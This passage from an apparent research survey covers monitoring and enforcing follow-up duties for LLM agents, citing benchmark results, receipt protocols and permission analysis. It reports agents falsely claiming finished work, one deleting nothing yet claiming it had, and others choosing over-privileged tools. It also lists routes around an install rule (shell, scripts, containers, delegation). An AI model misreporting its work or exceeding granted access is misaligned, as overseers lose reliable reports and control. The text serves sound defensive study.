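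The assumption can excuse the agent, much like a dispensation, but it's easy to make too broad. Suppose a policy author assumes that the mail server works throughout the session. If the server fails for one minute, the assumption is false for the whole trace, so the final evaluation excuses every missing notice, including those from hours when the server was working.

ContrAgent can also enforce a stricter rule, □(install → ○ notice), which requires the notice to be the agent's next action. After an install, ContrAgent rejects every other call until the agent sends the notice, but the agent can still stop without sending it.

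Agent-C has a rule type for later duties. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, would write the install rule like this:

```
After(install(package = p), True, notify(package = q), p == q)
```

Before each tool call, a solver checks whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy all the rules. Usually one could, so the agent may install the package and continue. But if another rule forbids the agent from calling `notify`, no continuation can satisfy all the rules, and Agent-C blocks the installation. This check would detect the gap in the AgenticRei policy, which required the agent to notify without permitting it to.

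When the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call, the solver checks whether the run can end there. If a notice is missing, Agent-C marks the ending as an error. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run with a safe ending complies with the rules, but the proof doesn't cover runs with an error ending. In their formal model, nothing follows an error ending, so the agent can't send the notice afterward.

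An After rule also can't refer to the result of the later call, so it can require the agent to call `notify` but can't require the notice to arrive.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can refuse the call that ends the task. Language models first translate a company's written manual into temporal rules. The software then turns the rules into a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines their results. Each position in the game records what the rest of the run must still satisfy. The software marks calls that would make a breach unavoidable and calls that would help fulfil an open duty.

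An agent finishes by calling `done`, which MENTOR blocks while a duty is open. MENTOR also adds the open duties and a suggested next call to each tool result. Unlike Agent-C, it can require that a later action succeed. In the paper's travel example, the duty to book stays open if the booking fails.

| System | While the notice is pending | When the agent tries to finish |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLTL | Does nothing about it | Lets the run end and lowers its score |
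| ContrAgent | Keeps the contract active | Reminds the agent, then fails the contract |
| Agent-C | Allows other calls that comply with the rules | Ends the run and marks it as an error |
| MENTOR | Reminds the agent after each call | Refuses, up to a preset number of calls |

### What the experiments measured

All four papers report that their system improves compliance, but most of the tests cover the order of calls, their arguments or what must happen before a call. Only MENTOR's tests clearly include a duty the agent must perform after the action that triggers it, and the results for that duty aren't reported separately from those for the other rules.

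Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, running each experiment three times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent kept to the policy, and utility is the share in which it also completed the task.

| Agent and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
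|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The perfect conformance is unsurprising, since Agent-C refuses every call that breaks its rules. The utility figures are more informative because they show that agents could still finish their work despite the refusals. The weakest model gained most, and the models tested date from 2025, so current ones might gain less. The violations that Kamath and colleagues describe include reading an order before identifying the customer and sending a refund to the wrong account. An enforcement point can prevent both by checking the call when the agent makes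 it. None of the violations they describe is a missed later duty, so the 100% conformance is little evidence of whether agents would send their notices.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of workflow, with 360 runs per model in each of three settings. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names like `tool_a`, so a model couldn't guess the procedure from them. In the first setting, the software only scored the finished run. In the second, "block-and-warn", it blocked a violating call but let it through if the agent immediately repeated it. In the third, "soft-block", it ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

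| Model | Scoring only | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised the average compliance score of five models, while soft-block gave three models their lowest score. The rules covered branching, order, arguments and the number of calls to each tool. The rules on call counts come closest to a later duty, because an agent that stops early may leave out a required call. Block-and-warn kept models working past points where they had stopped too early. But the count rules also penalise extra calls, so we can't tell how often an agent left out its last step.

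Soft-block could even cause a missed duty. If the software ends the run after the installation but before the notice, the agent can't send the notice. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping partway through a procedure can leave a system in an inconsistent state.

Xiao and colleagues used four benchmarks:

- **SOPBench** has customer-service tasks with written procedures. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden tasks that the agent correctly didn't carry out from 32% to 98%. Success on permitted tasks hardly changed, from 91% to 90%.
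- **AgentDojo** supplied recorded attacks on 22 models. Replaying them with ContrAgent cut the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%.
- **R-Judge** has 571 records of safe and unsafe agent behaviour. When ContrAgent flagged a record as unsafe, it was right 97% of the time, and it found 87% of the unsafe ones.
- **τ²-bench**, the successor to τ-bench, supplied 4,464 traces. Claude 3.7 got the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but never without breaking at least one procedural rule. Most of this came from a ban on sending the customer text and calling a tool in the same turn.

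The first two benchmarks test whether a monitor blocks the right calls, and the last two test whether it judges finished traces correctly. A separate demonstration of what the logic can express used four rules about order, history, call counts and confirmation before sending, none of which required a follow-up. The paper explains how ContrAgent would handle a missing confirmation after a refund, but no experiment tests such a duty on its own.

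MENTOR's tests include a task much like the install rule. When a user asks the agent to install software, the agent must first check the software's approval tier and run a vulnerability scan, and it must archive the scan report before ending the task. The task belongs to Operations, one of four domains from the MANTRA benchmark. Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as passed only if all five runs succeeded.

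| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (a game) | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

On AgentOrca, another benchmark, Qwen3-8B's score rose with MENTOR from 37% to 80% on banking tasks and from 23% to 92% on health care. These scores don't separate failures caused by a wrong argument, a skipped check or a missing report. The researchers varied the models that write the rules and interpret tool results, but they didn't test MENTOR with the refusal of `done` switched off. The size of some gains is also uncertain, because the paper's main results give Qwen3-8B 45% on Operations without MENTOR, while a later comparison gives it 28%.

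### Refusing to let the agent finish

Refusing `done` works around Schneider's limit by changing the rule. "A notice must follow every installation" has no point of no return, but "the agent may not finish while a notice is missing" does, and the monitor controls it:

□ (done → ∀*p*, *h*. ¬(¬notice(*p*, *h*) **S** install(*p*, *h*)))

Here *α* **S** *β* means that *β* happened at some point and *α* has been true at every step since. The inner brackets therefore describe an installation with no notice after it. The new rule is a safety property, and a monitor that can block calls can enforce it. If the agent finishes normally, it must have sent every notice. But the rule doesn't require the agent to finish, so an agent that never calls `done` can comply without sending anything.

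The refusal probably helps most when an agent forgets a duty. An agent that has finished testing package X but forgotten the notice is still running, still has its tools and gets a reminder of what is missing, so it needs to make only one more call.

Some coding tools offer a similar check. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can set up a Stop hook, a script that runs when the agent is about to end its turn and can send it back to work. A turn is often much shorter than a session, so the script can remind the agent sooner. But an agent may end its turn to ask a question. If the officer wants to know why the user needed package X and only the user knows, a script that blocks the agent from stopping until it sends the notice would keep it from asking. The script should let the agent stop to ask, with the notice still due. Anand and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. MENTOR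 controls only tool calls, so they don't consider it suitable for tasks that involve talking to people.

### Where the refusal fails

Refusing to let the agent finish can't help if the agent first crashes, runs out of money, tokens or permitted calls, or is shut down by a person. A guard model that advises the agent when it tries to finish has the same limitation. A monitor that runs separately can treat a long silence as the end of the session and record a failure so that someone can follow up, but the notice is still missing.

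On MANTRA, where an agent could make 40 calls, MENTOR stopped blocking `done` after 25, even if duties were still open. An agent that installed package X at call 26 could therefore finish at call 27 without reporting it. This probably mattered little in Operations, where agents without MENTOR made only about five calls per task, but an agent that makes a call every two seconds would reach the limit in 50 seconds.

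Removing the limit could let a mistaken monitor trap the agent. Anand and colleagues saw this with DynaGuard, a guard model they used for comparison. In one run of the software task, the agent had already archived the scan report, but DynaGuard kept blocking `done` because it wrongly classified the report as still missing. In an airline task, it blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, until the run reached its limit with no flight booked.

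MENTOR's own checks are deterministic, but they rely on a language model to interpret tasks and free-text results. With Qwen3-8B as the agent in the game domain, the share of tasks passed in all three runs was 80% when GPT-4.1 was the interpreter and 2% when Llama 3.1 was. If the interpreter misreads a result, MENTOR can track a nonexistent duty or miss a real one.

An agent may also ignore the reminder. ContrAgent lowered success on SOPBench's health-care tasks from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after receiving a message explaining the block, although it could have. Llama 3.1 sometimes kept repeating calls that MENTOR had blocked.

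For models whose word probabilities are accessible, MENTOR can apply more pressure. It prevents the model from writing the name of a blocked call such as `done`, and makes a call that would fulfil a duty more likely. If such a call starts with probability *p*, its new probability is

(*p* + 0.5*b*) / (1 + 0.5*b*)

in the simplest case, where a single token identifies the call and no other token is blocked or boosted. The counter *b* starts at 1 and increases each time the agent doesn't make the call. If *p* is 5% and *b* goes up by one each time, the probability is 37% at first, 53% at the next step and 73% at the fifth. With GPT-4.1 interpreting the results, this method raised Llama 3.1 from 21% to 38% on Operations compared with text reminders. But it lowered Gemma 4 from 77% to 57%, so extra pressure can make a more capable agent worse.

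A reminder at the end can also come too late. If the agent installs package X at second 0 and tests it for ten minutes, it first calls `done` at second 600. Refusing that call may get the notice sent, but the deadline passed 540 seconds earlier. Reminders after each tool result would come sooner, though they still depend on the agent.

If an agent never ends its session, the install rule can stay pending forever. A company could close the trace every hour and judge it then, but an agent that installs package X at minute 59 would have one minute to report it, while one that installs it at minute 1 would have 59. Giving each duty its own deadline is fairer, and lets the monitor detect a breach whether or not the session ends.

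### An experiment on later duties

The obvious starting point is MENTOR's software task, with the duty to archive the report replaced by the 60-second notice. Researchers could give the same agents the same tasks under five conditions:

1. The rule appears only in the instructions.
2. The duty also appears in the result of the installation.
3. The agent gets one reminder when it tries to finish.
4. The monitor refuses `done` until the agent sends the notice.
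5. The monitor refuses `done`, and the system sends a template notice shortly before the deadline.

The main measure should be the share of installations for which a correct notice reaches the officer within 60 seconds. It has to include runs that crash or end in an error, since leaving them out would hide the cases where the refusal can't work. The researchers should also deliberately cause some failures by stopping the agent after the installation, using up its budget or taking the mail server offline. Some installations should come early in a long task and others just before the end. Half of the runs could include no installation, to show how often a monitor requires a notice when none is due.

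Comparing the third and fourth conditions would show whether refusal achieves more than a reminder. If the results are equal, a company could use the reminder and avoid the risk of trapping its agents. The fifth condition would show how much of the remaining gap software can close without the agent.

The experiment would need many runs to support anything close to a guarantee. If all *n* independent installations have a notice, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that agents miss fewer than one notice in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 installations without a miss, and any change of model would require a new test.

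## Who performs the duty and what proves it

A company has to decide what proves that a notice reached the officer before it can count how many did. The table lists four kinds of proof, from weakest to strongest.

| Proof | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent says it sent a notice | The agent wrote that sentence | It may have sent nothing |
| The log contains the tool call | The agent asked the mail tool to send something | The tool may have failed |
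| The mail server accepted the message | The server took on the delivery | The message may be in a spam folder or the wrong mailbox |
| The officer's system acknowledged it | The right system received this notice | Nobody may have read it |

None of these proves that the notice is true, because the officer's system can issue a valid receipt for a false notice. The company therefore also has to compare the notice with the installer's record.

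### The agent's own report

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24%). Agents often make such claims after doing real work. In a separate case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. An agent that sends its notice to the wrong mailbox would make the same kind of mistake.

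Agents also report work they haven't done. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota while cleaning a Gmail account and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 10.3% of the reports involved agents misstating what they had done.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested agents based on twelve models by asking them to review sets of files. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file completely. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The tasks demanded thoroughness by design, and simpler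 ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming, so agents may report more accurately on a task as small as a single email.

The surrounding software partly causes some false reports. In the procurement experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the gate refused 86 steps by a small model, and in 70 of those cases the agent's reply read as if it had done the work. The agent didn't receive the refusal until the next turn. When the researchers gave it the refusal in the same turn, its reply read that way in none of 89 cases. A mail tool should return any error before the agent writes its report.

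False reports may be rarer when someone else can check. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that customer-service agents claimed success in 45% of the airline tasks and 47% of the retail tasks they failed, or about one run in ten overall. In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result, they claimed success in only 3% of failures. However, telecom is a single domain and may differ from the others in other ways.

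A second language model may not be a reliable check. Advani tested five models as judges of whether an agent had falsely claimed success. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, largely because confident wording misled them. Yang and colleagues had better results with FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the work records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The two studies used different tasks and methods, so the newer model may explain only part of the improvement. If the company can look up a receipt for a notice, it doesn't need a model to judge whether the notice was sent.

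### What a log can prove

A log of tool calls is better evidence than the model's own account because the model doesn't write the log. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the runtime (the software that executes the agent's tool calls) signs a receipt for each call. The receipt includes the tool's name, the time, and hashes (short fingerprints) of the input and output. The model has no access to the signing key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened. In tests with deliberately inserted errors, the system detected 94.2% of references to invented tool calls.

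These receipts protect against a model that makes things up, but not against the organisation running it. The same secret key both signs and verifies them, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. The signature also doesn't cover the facts the runtime extracts from the output, such as an email's sender. A checker who relies on those facts should recompute them from the original output and check that the output's hash matches the signed hash.

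*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines a stricter standard called agent non-repudiation. The record must bind together which agent acted, its inputs and outputs, and the action's place in the session, so that nobody, including the operator, can later deny or alter any of these without detection. Even this standard covers only what the system logged at the time. If the mail tool returned "sent" and then lost the message, the record of that response is genuine, but the officer still has not received the notice.

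If the mail server accepts the message, that is further evidence, since the server then has to deliver it or report a failure. But the failure report may arrive after the 60 seconds. The server will also accept mail for any valid address, including that of an officer who has changed jobs.

### A signed receipt from the recipient

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that the record should come from someone who was present but is independent of the agent, as with a notary. In most of the earlier schemes that the paper compares, the signer is the agent, its platform or a gateway that the agent's operator controls. Figuera's protocol, Sello, has the service that receives the agent's call sign the record:

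1. The agent presents an authorisation token, which contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner.
2. The service checks the token and records the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
3. It encrypts the record so that only the owner can read it, signs the encrypted record with its own key, and adds it to a public log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed.
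4. The owner finds the receipt by using a hash of the token, checks the signature and decrypts the record.

The agent and its operator never hold the service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt.

Joshi and colleagues propose something similar for AgenticRei. The security officer's system would confirm that it received the notice by issuing a verifiable credential, a signed digital statement that other systems can check. AgenticRei would store the credential in the same database as the duty, so a single query could list every duty issued that month with its deadline and its credential, if it has one. This could also work between organisations if they share a trusted source for checking signatures. The researchers are still building it, so there are no results yet.

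The credential should identify the particular duty and include a hash of the notice, so that one credential can't cover two installations.

Combining the credential with a register of duties fixes a weakness in Sello. An agent that never contacts a service leaves no receipt, and an owner looking only at receipts can't see that one is missing. AgenticRei registers the duty when it permits the installation, so a missing credential is visible. This still fails if the agent bypasses the installer and AgenticRei doesn't recognise the installation. The host could help by signing a receipt whenever new software appears on it, which would open a duty that the officer's receipt would later close.

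A missing credential is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a breach, because the officer's system might have received the notice and crashed before signing anything.

The rule also has to specify whether the deadline applies to sending the notice or receiving it. If the agent sends the notice at second 58 and the officer's system receives it at second 61, it is on time by the first measure but late by the second. The recipient's timestamp is reliable only if the recipient is. Figuera's protocol uses the public log's time to determine whether a signing key was still valid, because a compromised service could backdate its own timestamps. A company could also use a public log's time for deadlines, with a small allowance for the time it takes to add an entry.

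Figuera acknowledges that most services currently have no reason to issue receipts. This matters less for the install rule because the company controls the officer's system and can require it to issue them. But the company then runs both the agent and the recipient, so the receipt is weaker evidence for an outside regulator, who might suspect collusion. For the payments agent that reports to FinCEN, an outside body would sign the receipt.

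An automatic credential also can't prove that the officer read the notice. If the company wants the officer to be able to object or respond, it may need a person to acknowledge each notice. That gives the officer a duty too, which needs its own deadline and someone to cover it when the officer is on holiday.

### How approved work gets lost

A receipt can close a duty only if the systems involved still have a record that the duty is open. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested whether a person's decision survives the route from the model, through the runtime, to the workflow that carries it out. They studied approvals, not notification duties. Their standard has two parts: a rejected action must not happen, and an approved action that is still valid and feasible must be finished within a set limit. They define the work still owed as

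*P* = *A* ∖ done

where *A* is the set of actions authorised by the latest decision and "done" is the set of actions that the system's own state shows to be complete. The agent's statement that it has finished doesn't count.

They first tested the models on 100 retail cases, once with an approval and once with a rejection. Three models completed 293 of the 300 approved tasks and carried out none of the 300 rejected actions. In one of the seven failures, a model confused a customer's profile address with the address on an order. In another, a model lost track of an approved exchange when the conversation moved on before the work was finished. In the other five, a model asked for approval again, at least once for a good reason, because a price difference had appeared.

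The runtime caused much larger losses. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, can pause while it waits for a person's decision. When the pause came where parallel branches joined or where the workflow chose its next branch, CrewAI recorded the approval and kept its saved data intact, but it didn't put the approved step back on its schedule. As a result, 336 of 672 approved actions didn't run. After the researchers repaired the scheduling, all 672 ran.

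Google's Agent Development Kit had a related fault. When one reply approved two cancellations, the step that combined the confirmations lost one of them, so only one cancellation reached the tool. This happened in all three tasks with every model. The step lost no approvals when they came in separate replies.

The Agno framework had the opposite problem: it carried out actions whose approval was no longer valid. In one test, a person approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. While the run was paused, another authorised payment went through and the condition no longer held, but Agno resumed the saved call anyway. All four approved transfers went ahead in each of the three model set-ups. In a second test, the person withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one, but Agno executed the old transfer before it processed the new instruction.

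The last test covered public workflows for n8n, a tool for automating business processes. Of 59 workflows that the researchers could compare fairly, four carried out the protected action after the person chose "Reject". Three of these sent a customer reply, queued a video or published a post without checking which button the person pressed. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch wrote "Approved" into the status field.

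These figures don't estimate how often deployed systems fail. Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to cause trouble, and the CrewAI runs reuse 42 proposals under different conditions. The 50% loss probably reflects how many of those conditions triggered the fault. Still, a runtime that loses an approved action after a pause could lose a notice in the same way. A company can test this by pausing the agent between the installation and the notice, resuming it, and checking whether the notice reaches the officer's system.

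### Remembering a duty until later

Even if the runtime keeps everything, the agent has to remember the duty at the right moment. Psychologists call this prospective memory. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested it with a simulated week of 80 steps. The agent had deferred tasks, such as taking medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opened. At each step, it chose an everyday activity and decided whether any of these tasks were due. Some tasks changed or were cancelled during the week, and the menu of actions included decoys.

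The main score, F1, falls both when the agent misses a task and when it does something that isn't due. These are averages over eight models:

| Help given to the agent | F1 | Tasks carried over from an earlier day | Actions that weren't due, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 44.6% | 199 |
| A to-do list that it keeps itself | 62.8% | 37.5% | 134 |
| Reminders that it can switch on | 65.1% | 50.0% | 178 |
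| A reminder every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 35.7% | 489 |

GPT-5.4 did best, with an F1 of 79.1% when it could turn on reminders. More reminders didn't reliably help, because they also prompted agents to act when nothing was due. Only seven tasks in the week carried over between days, so the differences in that column are based on few attempts. Current models may well do better.

The 60-second notice should be easier to remember than most of these tasks because the agent has just seen the result of the installation. The 15-day report to FinCEN is more like the tasks that carried over from earlier days, because the agent might complete hundreds of other steps, or its session might end, before the report is due.

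*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) separates storing an intention from recognising when to act on it, which a to-do list tends to combine. Its memory system does both, and improved performance on two benchmarks while limiting unnecessary actions. For a duty with a fixed trigger and deadline, a timer can signal when to act.

An agent may benefit more from writing down its duties than from reading them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the agent completed 70% of the projects without a mistake when it kept its own record of finished and cancelled steps, compared with 55% when it received an accurate checklist. But it still repeated finished steps it shouldn't have. A company could let the agent keep such notes as a memory aid and rely on the company's register to determine what is still due.

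### When one agent installs and another should notify

Suppose agent A installs package X, and agent B is responsible for the team's messages. The install rule doesn't specify which of them must give the required notice.

The AgenticRei policy partly determines who must send the notice, because it uses the same variable for the agent that may install and the agent that must notify. If the engine gives the variable the same value in both places, whichever agent makes the install call must send the notice. That agent is A, whatever A and B have arranged. If A had asked B to install the package, B would have to send the notice, even though only A might know why the package was necessary.

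This is a sensible default, and a company can also allow transfers. The duty should stay with A until B accepts it and the register records the change, so that exactly one agent is responsible for each installation's notice at any moment. For example, if A asks B at second 5 and B accepts at second 8, the duty moves to B, provided B has permission to send the notice, as Irwin and colleagues' accountability check would require. If B hasn't accepted by second 20, A sends the notice itself.

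An agent that hands off work has to pass on the conditions attached to it. Bucci and Lu warn that when authority passes between systems, the receiving system often gets only some of the conditions. They also want a record from which it is possible to reconstruct who delegated what to whom. An instruction to "install package X" should therefore include the duty to notify and name the agent that must perform it.

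Experimental evidence suggests that agents in teams neglect shared responsibilities. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all based on the same model.

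With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program and less likely to try to fix it when they found that it missed patients. These behaviours accounted for most of the gap. On average, the single agent scored 24 points higher, but only 4 points higher once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

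Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the team's score by 26 points. A written safety specification raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. Telling every coder they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did a group chat or having agents review each other's work.

For the install rule, this evidence supports naming one agent and giving it the means to act. The evidence is indirect because the study used only Claude models and tested safety goals rather than notices. In a second task, a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained them less well. The duty to notify is also more specific than "make the system safe", so a team may be less likely to overlook it.

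Adding a dedicated agent can create new problems. In PM-Bench, a coordinator with three specialist agents checked for new information 1,661 times, compared with 106 for a single agent, but its F1 was 45.2% and it completed 10.7% of the tasks carried over from earlier days. In the Agno tests, when one agent handed approved work to a specialist, Claude Haiku 5.5 left some of it undone in seven episodes, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in one and GPT-6.1-Sol in none. The set-ups differed, so the counts can't be used to rank the models.

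Agent A also can't treat B's claim that it sent the notice as proof. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of a file review, more of the reviews covered every file, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete ones, depending on the model, still didn't disclose the gap. The duty should remain open until the register has the officer's receipt.

### Choosing between the agent, the system and a person

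If the duty is to report facts that the company's software already has, the system should normally perform it by sending a template notice, which can't get lost when one agent hands work to another. The agent has to contribute only if the officer also needs its reasons. A person should take over if the duty includes a decision that the company doesn't want to delegate, such as whether to accept the risk of leaving a vulnerable package on a live server.

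People are too slow and expensive for routine notices. If agents install 200 packages a day and each notice takes an engineer two minutes, that adds up to 6 hours and 40 minutes of work a day. An engineer is also unlikely to meet a 60-second deadline at night. It makes more sense to give people only the few cases where their judgement could change what happens next.

Bucci and Lu point out that an automated system can exercise only the authority that a person or organisation has granted it. The company should therefore name someone to be accountable for missed notices, even if software sends them all. That person needs access to the register of duties and the power to stop further installations.

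An experiment could settle much of the remaining choice about who should send the notices. Researchers could assign the same notices to the installing agent, a second named agent, the enforcement layer or an engineer on call. Some notices would need only facts, and others an explanation. The researchers would pause and restart some runs, because CrewAI lost approved work at that point. They would measure how many notices produced a receipt from the officer's system on time and how many matched the installer's record. Security officers who weren't told who sent each notice could judge whether it helped them decide what to do.

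If the agent's explanations didn't change the officers' decisions, the company could use the template alone. If they did, the system could send the facts immediately and the agent could add its reasons later. The engineer's notice would be worth paying for only where it led officers to better decisions than the other two did.

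## Whether conditions can be written in advance

The system can use a receipt to close a duty only if it recognised the installation that created the duty. The older models of conditional permission take this recognition for granted, because they assume that the policy author knows which actions are possible, which resources exist and which duties each action creates. But an agent with a command line can combine programs in ways nobody listed and create new files. A written rule can attach a duty only to an action it names, while a guard model might identify duties that nobody wrote down.

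### Four ways to install a package

Suppose the install rule applies to calls to a tool named `install_package`. The agent can put package X on host 12 without that tool in at least four ways:

- **Package command:** it types `apt-get install X` into a general shell tool.
- **Script:** it writes and runs `setup.sh`, which downloads and unpacks the package.
- **Container image:** it starts a container that already includes the package.
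- **Request to another agent:** it asks agent B, which has its own tools.

The rule covers none of them. If the company forbids everything its rules don't permit, an agent without a shell can't use the first three. But an agent that repairs servers usually needs a shell, so some other rule has to permit one. The installation then goes ahead without creating a duty, so the register of duties shows nothing outstanding.

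A company can write rules for shell commands too. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, describe CapScope, which splits each command into a program and its arguments and checks whether the beginning matches an entry in a list of permitted commands. It checks every part of a compound command, so it rejects `pytest && apt-get install X` if the list contains only the test program `pytest`. But `pytest` runs code from the project it is testing, and that code could install the package. Bouras and colleagues therefore still recommend running the process in a sandbox.

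*Permission Denied* (2026) describes limits on network access, files and privileges that also apply to every process the agent starts. For example, if the agent can't write to the system folders, a script it runs can't either. For work delegated to another agent, *MasDrift* (2026) proposes sending the policy with the work, so that the receiving agent can narrow the policy but not widen it.

| How package X arrives | Rule on `install_package` | Rule on shell commands | Limits inherited by processes |
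|---|---|---|---|
| Package command | Missed | Caught if the rule covers the package manager | Blocked outside the writable folders |
| Script | Missed | Catches the start of the script, not its contents | Blocked outside the writable folders |
| Container image | Missed | Caught if the rule covers the container program | Missed if a background service starts the container |
| Request to agent B | Missed | Missed | Missed unless B has the same limits |

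Inherited limits can block an installation, but they are poor triggers for a duty. The operating system detects only an attempt to write a file, and the officer can't tell from this that the agent was installing package X, or why.

### Plans that need different permissions

Even a policy that names every form of installation doesn't determine whether the agent will need to install anything. If a service on host 12 has failed, the agent might fix it by installing package X or by restoring an old configuration file. Only installing the package requires permission to install and creates a duty to notify. The policy's author can't tell in advance which fix the agent will choose, and the agent may not be able to choose until it has read the logs.

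Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records locally, or it can retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be essential to that plan, although the task doesn't require any of the extra access. Software that finds the smallest set of permissions for a given plan can therefore still grant too much. They recommend looking for a plan π such that

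π ∈ Π_q(*g*) and *A*(π) ⊆ *G*

Here Π_q(*g*) is the set of plans that achieve goal *g* with at least quality *q*, *A*(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and *G* is the set of permissions the agent already has. If no plan fits within those permissions, the agent can request a specific extension, offer a reduced result or ask the user what to do.

Agents don't reliably choose the plan that needs less privilege. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 tasks, each of which could be done with any of three ordinary tools or three more powerful ones. Six of the models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks while they still had an ordinary one to try. Temporary errors made this more common. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 turned to a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

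Telling the agent how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added a label and a cost to every tool description in the same tasks. This cut the premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, though most models only delayed using them until they had tried the ordinary tools. When an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool was also added, the best result was a rise in the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Nearly half the tasks were still not completed that way, so the enforcement point can't leave the choice to the agent.

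Sometimes a task has no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) counts one grant as smaller than another only if it allows some of the same operations and no others. By that definition, two grants are minimal for reading project details in Google's BigQuery database service. One allows 286 operations on 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data. The other is read-only but allows 565 operations on 27 services. Neither is smaller than the other, so a company has to decide which risk it prefers. This happened in 3.2% of the tasks that Xu generated from Google's permission tables and in about 30% to 33% of those from Microsoft's. Real agents may meet such cases more or less often.

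### Restrictions lost on the way to the credential

A well-chosen permission can lose its limits when a system turns it into a credential. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user lets an agent send summary *S* to Alice. The policy correctly records the summary and the recipient, but the system issues a credential that means only "may send mail". If the agent then sends the summary to Bob, the mail service finds the credential valid and delivers the message. Credentials can also go out of date, as with shared limits and revoked permissions, but this one was already too broad when the system issued it.

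Zhou and Zhang express the missing requirement as

α(ℰ(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

*P* is the approved policy, and *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. ℰ gives every effect those controls allow, and α restates these effects in the policy's terms. ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. In words, the controls must allow only what the user approved.

In the mail example, the approved set has one member:

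⟦*P*⟧ = {send *S* to Alice}

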